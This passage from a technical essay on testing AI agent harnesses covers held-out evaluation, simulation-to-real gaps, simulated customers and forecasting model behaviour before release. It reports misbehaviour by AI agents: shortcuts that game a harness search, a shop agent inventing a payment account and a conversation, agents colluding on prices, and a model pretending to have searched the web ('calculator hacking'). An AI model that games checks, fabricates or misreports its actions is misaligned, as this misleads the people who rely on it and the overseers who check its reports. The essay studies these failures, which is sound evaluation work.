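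Developers therefore need to stop changing the winning candidate, run it once on cases that played no part in choosing it, and report that result. Because they test only one candidate, the result needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and the luck that helped the candidate win no longer inflates the estimate. Any cases that guide a choice are selection cases, whatever they are called, including the second set of tasks in Self-Harness.

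The fresh set may have to be larger than the old one. Even if the control's true effect were as large as the first result suggested, another 200 cases would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 70% of the time, and the true effect of a selected candidate is probably smaller than its first result suggests.

The sign test also gives every case the same weight. Suppose eight of the nine breakages are unfinished tickets. In the ninth, a call is rejected, so the agent looks for the incident manager, finds someone with the same name at another company and emails the customer's records there. The test gives that email, which staff can't recall, the same weight as any one of 24 wrong priorities that they can correct.

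One such email in 200 cases gives only a rough estimate of how often the mistake happens. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36, or between roughly one and 275 emails a month on a desk that handles 10,000 tickets a month. Developers should run the case many more times with and without the control to find out whether the control causes the mistake. Until they know, rejecting the candidate makes sense, despite its 24 repairs.

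Averages can also hide harm in published results. Wang and colleagues tested a method that gives an agent memories of earlier tasks. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's average ScienceWorld score from 23.1 to 29.5, but the share of runs ending in a fatal mistake also rose, from 27.9% to 30.3%. That increase is small and could be due to chance, but developers who looked only at the average would miss it.

### Shortcuts that raise only the search score

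A candidate can also score well because its author built the answers into it. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in an automatic search. They let GPT-5.4 revise a harness using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for the final measurement.

Edits could not mention particular tasks, tests or internal names from the software under repair, and their code could not react to words found only in certain tasks. Code also had to add an ability, such as running a test or installing a missing package. General advice belonged in the prompt or memory, because code that only inserts advice cannot reliably detect when the advice applies.

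Zhang and colleagues compared their system, HarnessCompass, with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), an earlier automatic search without these restrictions. They also added the parts of their own system one at a time:

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Restrictions on edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Restrictions and the agent's own feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
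| Complete HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE gained nine points on the tasks it had studied but only about three on the others. With the restrictions, the two gains were much closer, at 8.0 and 6.8 points.

The next addition was to ask agents that had failed a task what had been awkward about the harness. This raised the score on the search tasks by four points (only two tasks out of 50) and lowered the held-out score by 2.6 points (about 12 tasks out of 450). A developer who saw only the search tasks would have kept the worse harness. The complete system, which revises code and guidance separately and then merges the compatible edits, recovered the loss.

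The harness also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had played no part in the search. Its score on the held-out tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, a gain less than half the size of GPT-5.4's. This suggests that some of the repairs were generally useful, while others suited GPT-5.4 in particular.

The restrictions are instructions in the prompt of the model that writes the edits, so they work only when the model follows them. A company can add a search for copied names and numbers, as Parashar and colleagues did, but the search won't catch every shortcut. This is another reason to keep the held-out cases away from the model that writes the edits.

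### Harness changes against extra attempts

An automatic search runs the agent on the same tasks many times. Its users could instead use that computing time for extra attempts with the old harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses under equal budgets in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*.

The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks that corrects faults in 28 tasks of the previous version. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. All methods started from a harness with a single tool, a command line, and had a budget of five attempts per task:

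- In parallel sampling, the agent makes five independent attempts and then selects one.
- In sequential refinement, it reads a summary of its previous attempt before trying again.
- In harness evolution, a model revises one harness for all tasks over five rounds. The researchers used AHE for this but switched off the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere.
- In harness scaling, a model revises the harness separately for each task.

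Editing the harness didn't count toward the budget. Counting it would have put harness evolution at a further disadvantage. The methods had no access to the benchmark's tests in one version of the experiment, but in the other they could use the tests as feedback and to choose an answer. In the table, pass@1 is the success rate for one answer, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts. All figures are averages over the three models.

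| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than making no changes, and parallel sampling did best. The 0.8-point difference is too small to show harm, since the unchanged harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one measurement and 56.9% in another. The result for GPT-5.4 is more worrying, because harness evolution lowered its score from 75.3% to 69.7%. A model that has to judge its own work can apparently make a harness worse.

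With tests, the pass@1 comparison favours parallel sampling. The tests pick a correct answer from its five attempts whenever there is one, so its pass@1 and pass@5 scores are the same. After harness evolution, the agent gets only one attempt at pass@1 with the chosen harness. Parallel sampling's lead shrinks from 12.3 points at pass@1 to three at pass@5, where harness evolution was ahead with GPT-5.4, at 89.3% against 87.1%. A live service desk has no test that shows whether the current ticket has been handled correctly, so the results without tests are a better guide to what extra attempts could achieve there.

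Wang and colleagues next divided the tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final measurement. On those 34, both the original and the evolved harness averaged 63.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Each task is worth 2.9 points, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. Doubling the budget with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help. The evolved harness scored 63.0% on the held-out tasks, compared with 63.3% for the original.

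The edits were usually reasonable responses to individual failures. In harness scaling, for instance, the model recorded which version of a program to install and how to count the tokens in a particular dataset. Such notes save time on a task the agent has seen but rarely help it solve a new one. The hardest tasks remained unsolved. Wang and colleagues suggest that a harness has little room to improve results on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve.

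The gains were much larger in long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover, and its score rewards winning in few moves. Over the 25 public games, harness scaling raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, an increase of about 80% for each model. On five long simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were 13.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

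These experiments started from well-developed harnesses, so the gains didn't come from adding features that every good harness already has. On ARC-AGI-3, the agents wrote small programs, such as one that compares two images of the game, and used each about ten times. However, the equal budget there was 2,000 game moves, and running these programs didn't count toward it. In both sets of games, the agent also adapted the harness to the game it was playing, which is closer to an engineer writing a tool during a long outage than to a company writing a rule for future tickets.

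The enterprise results look more favourable to reusable changes, since Esakkiraja and colleagues measured gains of 15.1 to 31.7 points on held-out tasks in three simulated workplaces. The difference may come from the tasks, because business software often has strict input formats and unwritten conventions that a harness can handle once for every task. Repeated attempts do little to overcome such faults. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but an agent that succeeds 2% of the time has only about a 10% chance.

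Esakkiraja and colleagues compared their harness with the original one, two other harnesses and automatic prompt optimisation, but they didn't give the original agent extra attempts of equal cost in any of these comparisons. The gains on held-out tasks can't come from repetition during the search, because the search never ran those tasks. But a company can't tell from these results whether extra attempts would have achieved as much.

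In a simulated enterprise, developers can easily compare one attempt under the new harness with five attempts by the old agent. They run the old agent five times on each held-out case, resetting the records each time, and have the model choose one result without access to the checker's verdict. The comparison should also include future costs, because the company pays only once for the harness search but would pay for four additional attempts on every ticket.

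### When attempts cannot be repeated

Supporters of harness changes could reply that a live agent often has no second attempt. For example, it can't issue a refund five times and keep the best result. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* that parallel attempts are difficult in company systems because these are shared, hard to copy and full of actions that nobody can undo. If one attempt deletes a record, the others can no longer read it.

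Applying this argument to the choice between extra attempts and harness changes is an inference that the cited work did not test. The argument is strongest for actions that change records or reach customers, and weaker for much of the work before them. An agent can diagnose an outage five times from the same alerts, or draft five replies and send one. Even for a refund, it can compare several plans before making the payment.

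Li and colleagues also offer a way to test actions without executing them. When the agent proposes an action, a second model looks up the relevant records with read-only tools and predicts the software's reply. It can run a short program to compute exact results, such as the new text of an edited document. The agent then continues as if the action had happened. After several simulated runs, the system selects one to execute.

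With DeepSeek-V4-Pro making the predictions, the success rate on tau-bench's airline tasks rose from 62% with one imagined run to 86% with sixteen. On office tasks involving three applications, it rose from 12.5% to only 23.2%. Background workflows would probably make the method less reliable at a company, because reading a record doesn't necessarily reveal what will happen when the agent changes it. The leading models that Gupta and colleagues tested were consistently bad at predicting such side effects. For actions that can trigger them, a control that checks the call before it goes out has an advantage over extra attempts.

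The reply doesn't justify a harness change that fails on new tasks, though. In Wang and colleagues' held-out test on Terminal-Bench, the evolved harness was no more likely than the other to succeed on a single attempt.

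## Where the simulated workplace differs from the real one

To learn whether a control will work on a live desk, developers have to compare the simulation with that desk. Held-out cases and CoreCraft's gains on other benchmarks can't show this, because neither involves a real workplace.

### Four kinds of difference

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from robotics. If $\psi_s$ is an agent's score in the simulation and $\psi_r$ is its score on the same measure in the real workplace, the gap for an agent $\pi$ is

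$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi) .$$

They trace the gap to differences in what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds and what counts as success.

For someone testing a control, the size of the gap matters less than whether the control changes it. With $H$ for the old harness and $H'$ for the new one, the definition gives

$$[\psi_s(H')-\psi_s(H)]-[\psi_r(H')-\psi_r(H)]=G(H')-G(H) .$$

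If simulated customers are easier than real ones and raise the harness's score by ten points both with and without the control, the simulation still measures the control's gain correctly. But the measured gain is wrong when the control depends on something that differs at the real company. The office examples below are invented.

Observation covers everything the agent reads. Liu and colleagues' main example comes from a study of tool calls in several languages. When requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied Chinese words into fields that accept only English values. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi, so unfamiliarity with a language is unlikely to be the main cause.

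Suppose a simulated service desk has only English tickets, and the agent occasionally misspells a category. Developers add a control that replaces any unknown category with "Other". At the company's Lisbon office, where tickets are in Portuguese, the agent enters "impressora" instead of "printer". The control changes this to "Other", which sends the ticket to a queue nobody reads. Without the control, the software would have rejected the word and the agent could have corrected it.

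A control that works in the simulation can be useless if the live agent has different tools. In a simulation with a single tool for resetting passwords, developers can block that tool until the identity check succeeds. If the live agent also has an older tool for contractors' accounts, it can reset a password without triggering the control. Liu and colleagues recommend testing agents with redundant and similarly named tools, because tools overlap more in real workplaces than in tidy training environments.

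A simulated workplace can differ from the real one in how long actions take, as well as in which errors occur. For example, a simulated directory might grant access to a folder immediately, while the real one takes 15 minutes. A control that keeps the ticket open until the employee can open the folder would work well in the simulation. In the real workplace, the same control could cause harm, because the agent might conclude during the delay that the grant had failed and add the employee to a group with broader permissions.

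Finally, a simulation may measure success without counting the time and money spent. If a program approves every refund instantly, a control that requires approval can prevent mistakes without causing any delay. At the real company, each approval might take a supervisor five minutes and make a customer wait until morning. Liu and colleagues give similar examples of agents that ignore delays and fees because their training rewarded only correct answers.

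Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't measure how much each difference contributes. It says that the mismatch in how the world responds is often the most severe, but also that changes to rewards cause the largest drops in performance. A company therefore can't use the paper to decide which difference to fix first.

### People in place of simulated customers

Researchers have measured the simulated customer more thoroughly than most other parts of the simulation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran tau-bench with 451 people playing the customers instead of a language model. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and gave them a customer's goal and background to act out. The participants chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and then rated it in a survey.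 Three separate groups each covered the same 165 airline and retail tasks, for 495 conversations in total. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100, giving each the same weight. Four concern behaviour, such as the share of a customer's messages that contain a polite phrase. For each such measure, with value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

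$$\mathrm{Dice}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} .$$

If people do something in 30% of their messages and the simulator does it in 10%, the score is $100\times20/40=50$. A simulator that did it in 90% would also score 50, so developers need the original percentages to know which way to correct it. Small differences can also produce low scores when the behaviour is rare. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and the simulator never does, the score is zero.

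The outcome component groups the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, at each level, compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with real ones. The last component compares survey answers.

| Component | Another group of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Best result from any simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
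| Questions and expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 83.1 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The people scored 92.7 instead of 100 because the three groups differed somewhat from one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall, with a score of 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall but matched people on the agent's success rates. A simulator whose messages don't sound like a customer's can therefore still be useful for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

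Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was with people. It failed 36.4% of tasks with people but only 22.2% with the easiest simulator, a drop of nearly two-fifths.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers who cooperate too readily and volunteer too much information. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. In one task, a person trying to return an air purifier gave their name and postcode as "Daiki Johnson 80273", revealed other details only when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

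Differences between simulated and real customers can hide a faulty control. Suppose a control blocks account lookups until the customer has given a name, postcode and order number in a single message. Most simulated customers would comply, but many real ones would split the details across three short messages and have to start again.

The simulators also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

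The participants often disagreed with tau-bench's checker. They said that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it passed had failed or only partly succeeded. The participants may have been mistaken, because a customer can't see whether a refund reached the database. But the checker may also have rejected valid solutions, and later audits found faults in the tasks and checks of this version of tau-bench.

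Prompting the simulated customers to behave more like people did not make them more realistic overall. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The simulator's estimates of the agent's success rates also became less accurate. This test used one prompt and one model, so others might do better.

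The participants weren't real customers. Someone paid to act out a lost booking won't lose a holiday, so they may give up sooner or complain less than a real customer would. But a real customer might know their own order better than a participant reading it from a sheet, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The researchers also used a language model to discard conversations with poor role-playing, which may have removed some of the careless or confused behaviour that real customers show.

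Many of the simulators were older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest from OpenAI was GPT-5.1. The study gives little reason to assume that current models would do better, though they may. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Greater general ability reliably went with more realistic behaviour only among OpenAI's models.

### The range of real behaviour

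The index mostly compares averages. If half of a company's customers are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that makes every customer moderately talkative could match the average message length without resembling either group. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the whole range of behaviour.

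One study took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI assistants. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals in new conversations. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. A program then sorted these descriptions into 500 groups by similarity.

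If a fraction $P(c)$ of real users and $Q(c)$ of simulated users falls into group $c$, and $M(c)$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)} .$$

The measure is zero when real and simulated users are spread across the groups in the same proportions. To check that the groups were meaningful, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same group, and tried to pick the odd one out. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

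Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users. For writing, the lowest was 0.411, from UserLM-8b, but this result may be too favourable because the model was trained on WildChat itself. Given the descriptions, a simple classifier could tell real from simulated users with at least 90.9% accuracy for every simulator.

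In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who rejected a solution or asked for an alternative. It rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and it added many greetings, thanks and enthusiastic remarks. The tau-bench study also found excessive politeness.

Mehri and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by choosing at random between two simulators for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the coding divergence from 0.246 to 0.226, about 9% of the way to the value for real users. For writing, the best combination had a divergence of 0.401, compared with 0.411 for the best single simulator. Five of the eleven combinations did worse on coding than the better of their two simulators alone. Mixing takes little extra effort and can help when the simulators behave differently, but most of the gap remained.

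Part of the gap may come from a difference in assistants. The real users talked to the assistants in WildChat, while the simulated ones talked to a recent Qwen model, and people respond differently to different answers. The comparison between two sets of real users didn't include this difference. The real users were also asking for help with code or text, and customers asking a company for a refund may behave differently.

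The rankings changed considerably between the two studies. Humanlm-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, was nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding but came last on tau-bench, with an index of 46.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also near the bottom on tau-bench. A company therefore can't choose a simulated customer from a general ranking and has to compare the candidates with its own customers.

### A simulated shop and a real one

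Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has tested agents in both a simulated business and a real one. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, describe the simulated one, in which an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies using information about real firms. Customers are only a formula, shown here in simplified form:

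$$q=b\,f(p)\,w\,v+\text{noise}$$

In the simulation, a product's sales depend on its usual sales, its price, the weather, the date and the variety of goods, and can't exceed the stock. The simulated customers can't ask for a discount.

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,217.93 in cash and goods, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Many failures began when an agent assumed an order had arrived on the morning of its delivery date, although it arrived later that day. The agent tried to restock the machine, failed, and treated the short delay as a crisis. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee continued, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Agents often stopped selling long after their memory had filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that the length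 of the record alone explains the failures.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put a similar agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees bought real goods and messaged the agent on Slack. Parts of the business were still artificial, since the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

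Customers quickly talked the agent into giving them discounts and free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and told customers to send money to an account it had invented. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only promised to remember the request. On 31 March, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and the next day it claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

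In a second phase, the shop used newer Claude models and a different harness. Anthropic's report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), says the agent did better when it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent could also always see what it had paid for each item. Weeks with losses became rare, though the newer models probably contributed too.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the whole sale. A checker that counted only discounts would have scored this change as a success.

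The table compares the main failures in the real shop with those that Backlund and Petersson report. Neither source gives a complete list.

| Real shop | Vending-Bench |
|---|---|
| Gave discounts and free goods to customers who asked | Impossible, because customers couldn't write |
| Passed up a generous offer from a customer | Impossible for the same reason |
| Sold goods below cost | Similar: GPT-4o mini set prices too low and limited its profit |
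| Invented a payment account | No such case reported |
| Claimed to be a person and sent alarmed emails to security staff | Similar: agents acted on false beliefs and sent alarmed emails |
| Spent a night exchanging grand messages with the chief executive agent | Similar: agents wrote hundreds of messages without useful work |
| Agreed to an onion contract that US law forbids | Impossible, because no customer could propose it |
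| Offered an employee security work below the minimum wage | Impossible, because there were no employees |
| Accepted an unproven claim about how colleagues had voted | Impossible, because there were no colleagues |

The simulation showed that an agent could turn a false belief into a long series of pointless actions, but it missed most failures that began with a customer's request. Some of these omissions would be easy to correct. Anthropic suspects that the discounts came from the model's training to be helpful, and a simulated customer asking for a discount might have exposed the same weakness. The onion contract is harder to anticipate, because the designer of a simulated snack shop would have to think of a 1958 law on onion futures.

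Missed deliveries, by contrast, caused many of the worst runs in Vending-Bench, but Anthropic doesn't report any in the real shop and says the agent there monitored its stock successfully. The difference may be due to a better model or to the people around the agent. Employees in the shop questioned the agent's claims and corrected it, while an agent in difficulty in Vending-Bench mostly received an automatic message to continue. A control written for the failures in Vending-Bench might therefore have prevented something that seldom happened in the shop.

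These comparisons are uncontrolled because Vending-Bench tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the shop used later models, a different harness and, in its second phase, several agents. Anthropic's employees also tried to trick the agent from the start, so the failure rate there is a poor guide to the rate in an ordinary shop.

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the new version uses lessons from real deployments and adds adversarial suppliers and delivery problems over a simulated year. Simulations can also reveal failures that would not arise in a single shop. In *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Vending Times reported that three current models coordinated their prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.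 But agents may recognise that they are in a simulation. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson described this recognition as part of an agent's business decisions.

### Auditing fidelity

A company can't measure every difference between its simulation and its workplace, so an audit should start with the facts the controls depend on. The ticket-priority control depends on saved impact and urgency ratings, and on the update tool being the only way to change a priority. Differences in the tone of tickets would hardly affect this control, but if 2% of simulated tickets and 40% of real ones have no ratings, it will reject far more updates on the live desk.

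The next step is to collect a live sample. For a service desk, it could have four parts, and the numbers here are only starting points:

- 300 of last quarter's tickets, picked at random from all teams and weeks, including abandoned ones
- 100 tool calls, run on both the simulated software and a test account of the real software
- 50 cases in which people play the customer, covering easy and hard tasks in every area
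- 100 closed tickets, followed for a month to see whether the customer came back

Spreading the tickets over teams and weeks matters because tickets from the same source tend to be similar. For example, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers more than 500 users of only seven real vending machines. Such a sample provides more information about differences between customers than between locations.

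The developers then split the 300 tickets randomly into two halves, so they can use one to improve the simulation and the other to measure it. Zhou and colleagues recommend the same separation for conversations with people. The developers can also compare the two halves with each other to see how much difference to expect by chance, as Mehri and colleagues did with two sets of real users.

With 150 tickets, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about

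$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{150}}\approx0.073,$$

or seven percentage points. That is enough to distinguish 30% from 10%, but for rare situations developers have to search the full log or ask the staff.

| Difference | What to measure | When to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Languages, attachments, missing fields, conflicting records | No control or important decision depends on it |
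| What the agent can do | Every tool and permission, compared with the live list | The extra or missing tool can't produce an effect that a control should prevent |
| How software responds | Replies, delays, background changes | The control gives the same result across the range found in the test account |
| How people respond | Short answers, corrections, refusals, the agent's success rate | The control's gain is similar with people and simulated customers |
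| What counts as success | Returning customers, staff time, waiting time, complaints | The checker's verdict still favours the control after these costs |

Some differences are impractical to remove, but developers can test whether they matter with domain randomisation, a robotics method that Liu and colleagues recommend for agents. Developers vary an uncertain feature of the simulation instead of trying to get it exactly right. For example, if the live directory takes between one and 15 minutes to grant access, they can test the control with several delays in that range and a few beyond it.

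Suppose a control raises the success rate from 70% to 80% with talkative simulated customers, and from 55% to 65% with terse ones. If real customers are terse, a simulation with talkative customers overestimates the success rate, but the gain is ten points either way. The developers can therefore use that simulation to decide whether to keep the control, but not to estimate how many tickets will fail. If the control instead lowered the success rate with terse customers from 55% to 50%, they would have to make the simulated customers more realistic or test the control with people before keeping it.

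Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, with simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks, to see whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stay the same. A check with only 50 cases can reveal a control that confuses most people, but it is too small to confirm a gain of a few points. The developers can run each case with both harnesses, using different people so that nobody already knows the answer, and read every conversation in which the results differ.

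Developers should record the measured size of each difference they accept, the controls it could affect and the changes that would require a new test. A 15-minute delay may be harmless until somebody adds a control with a 10-minute limit. New software, a new group of customers or a new tool can also invalidate an earlier measurement, even when the harness stays the same.

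## Forecasting live behaviour and deciding on release

Before developers can use a simulated failure rate as a forecast for the live desk, they have to correct it for the mix of cases. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of ordinary tickets and 20% of difficult ones, and the developers have run equal numbers of both. The overall failure rate in the simulation is

$$0.5\times0.02+0.5\times0.20=0.11 .$$

If 95% of live tickets are ordinary and 5% are difficult, the forecast is

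$$0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.20=0.029 .$$

On a desk that handles 10,000 tickets a month, that means 290 failures instead of 1,100. For any number of case types, the forecast is $F=\sum_k w_k f_k$, where $w_k$ is the live share of type $k$ and $f_k$ is its failure rate.

This corrects the ticket mix but not the failure rates. For instance, if simulated customers are too cooperative, the agent may fail on 40% of difficult tickets in live use, compared with 20% in simulation. The table shows the effect of this and two other errors.

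| True situation | Live failure rate |
|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.9% |
| Difficult tickets fail at 40% instead of 20% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary tickets fail at 4% instead of 2% | 4.8% |
| 10% of tickets are difficult instead of 5% | 3.8% |

The 20-point error on difficult tickets adds 100 failures a month, while a two-point error on ordinary tickets adds 190 because there are so many of them. With 100 cases of each type, the forecast has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, nearly all of it from the ordinary cases. Increasing the ordinary cases to 1,000 would reduce it to about 0.5 points.

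Reweighting can't account for a type of ticket that the simulation lacks. If 1% of live tickets belong to such a type and the agent fails on all of them, the live failure rate will be about one percentage point higher than the forecast.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can avoid estimating the mix by drawing their cases directly from past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The company takes a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying information and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response. A grading model checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of responses that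 show a given misbehaviour is the forecast for it. After release, the same grading model checks the new model's real responses.

This is a form of log replay, but it avoids the usual problem of the log no longer matching what the new model has done, because the new model writes only one response. For the same reason, it misses failures that develop over several turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they studied chats, and the result may not hold for tasks such as a refund that takes nine tool calls.

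The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The main results use these later forecasts. The researchers couldn't have fitted them to the outcomes, but anyone deciding on the release in March would have had only the first set. For the three earlier releases, they made all the forecasts in retrospect.

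The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. The first uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The second assumes each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

| Comparison | Deployment simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the live rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Right in 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging prompts right in 7 of 13 (54%) |
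| Direction of change, all comparable cases | Right in 20 of 27 | Challenging prompts right in 16 of 27 |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, disallowed content | Better in 6 of 9 | Challenging prompts |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, all kinds | Better in 11 of 20 | Previous model's rates |

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five comparisons in which only deployment simulation was right; there were none in which only the challenging prompts were right. A sign test on these five results gives $p\approx0.06$, and the comparisons aren't fully independent because some concern the same kind of misbehaviour in successive releases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist content, which no model had produced in that test, so the test couldn't indicate a direction.

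OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts of rates. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. On average, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the rates would not change. They were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 others. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use the forecasts only where they work best.

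The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

### Separating errors in the simulation from changes in use

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users ask for different things after the release. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on older ones. If $r$ is its live rate, $\hat r_{\text{old}}$ its simulated rate on the older conversations and $\hat r_{\text{own}}$ its simulated rate on its own, then

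$$\frac{\hat r_{\text{old}}}{r}=\frac{\hat r_{\text{own}}}{r}\times\frac{\hat r_{\text{old}}}{\hat r_{\text{own}}} .$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the error from the simulated environment, and the second is the effect of using older conversations. The two can cancel, so a forecast can be right by luck if, for example, the environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it.

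Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since corrected this mismatch.

A company can make the same comparison before it tests a new harness. It runs the current agent in the simulation on last month's tickets and compares the result with the agent's live failure rate that month. If the simulated rate is 2% and the live rate is 4%, a change in the tickets can't explain the gap. Doubling every later forecast would correct for the gap only if the simulation's error affects the old and new harnesses equally.

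For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the live rate varied more across the months of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of this variation, but it is still a reason to use the most recent tickets and to avoid relying on a single week.

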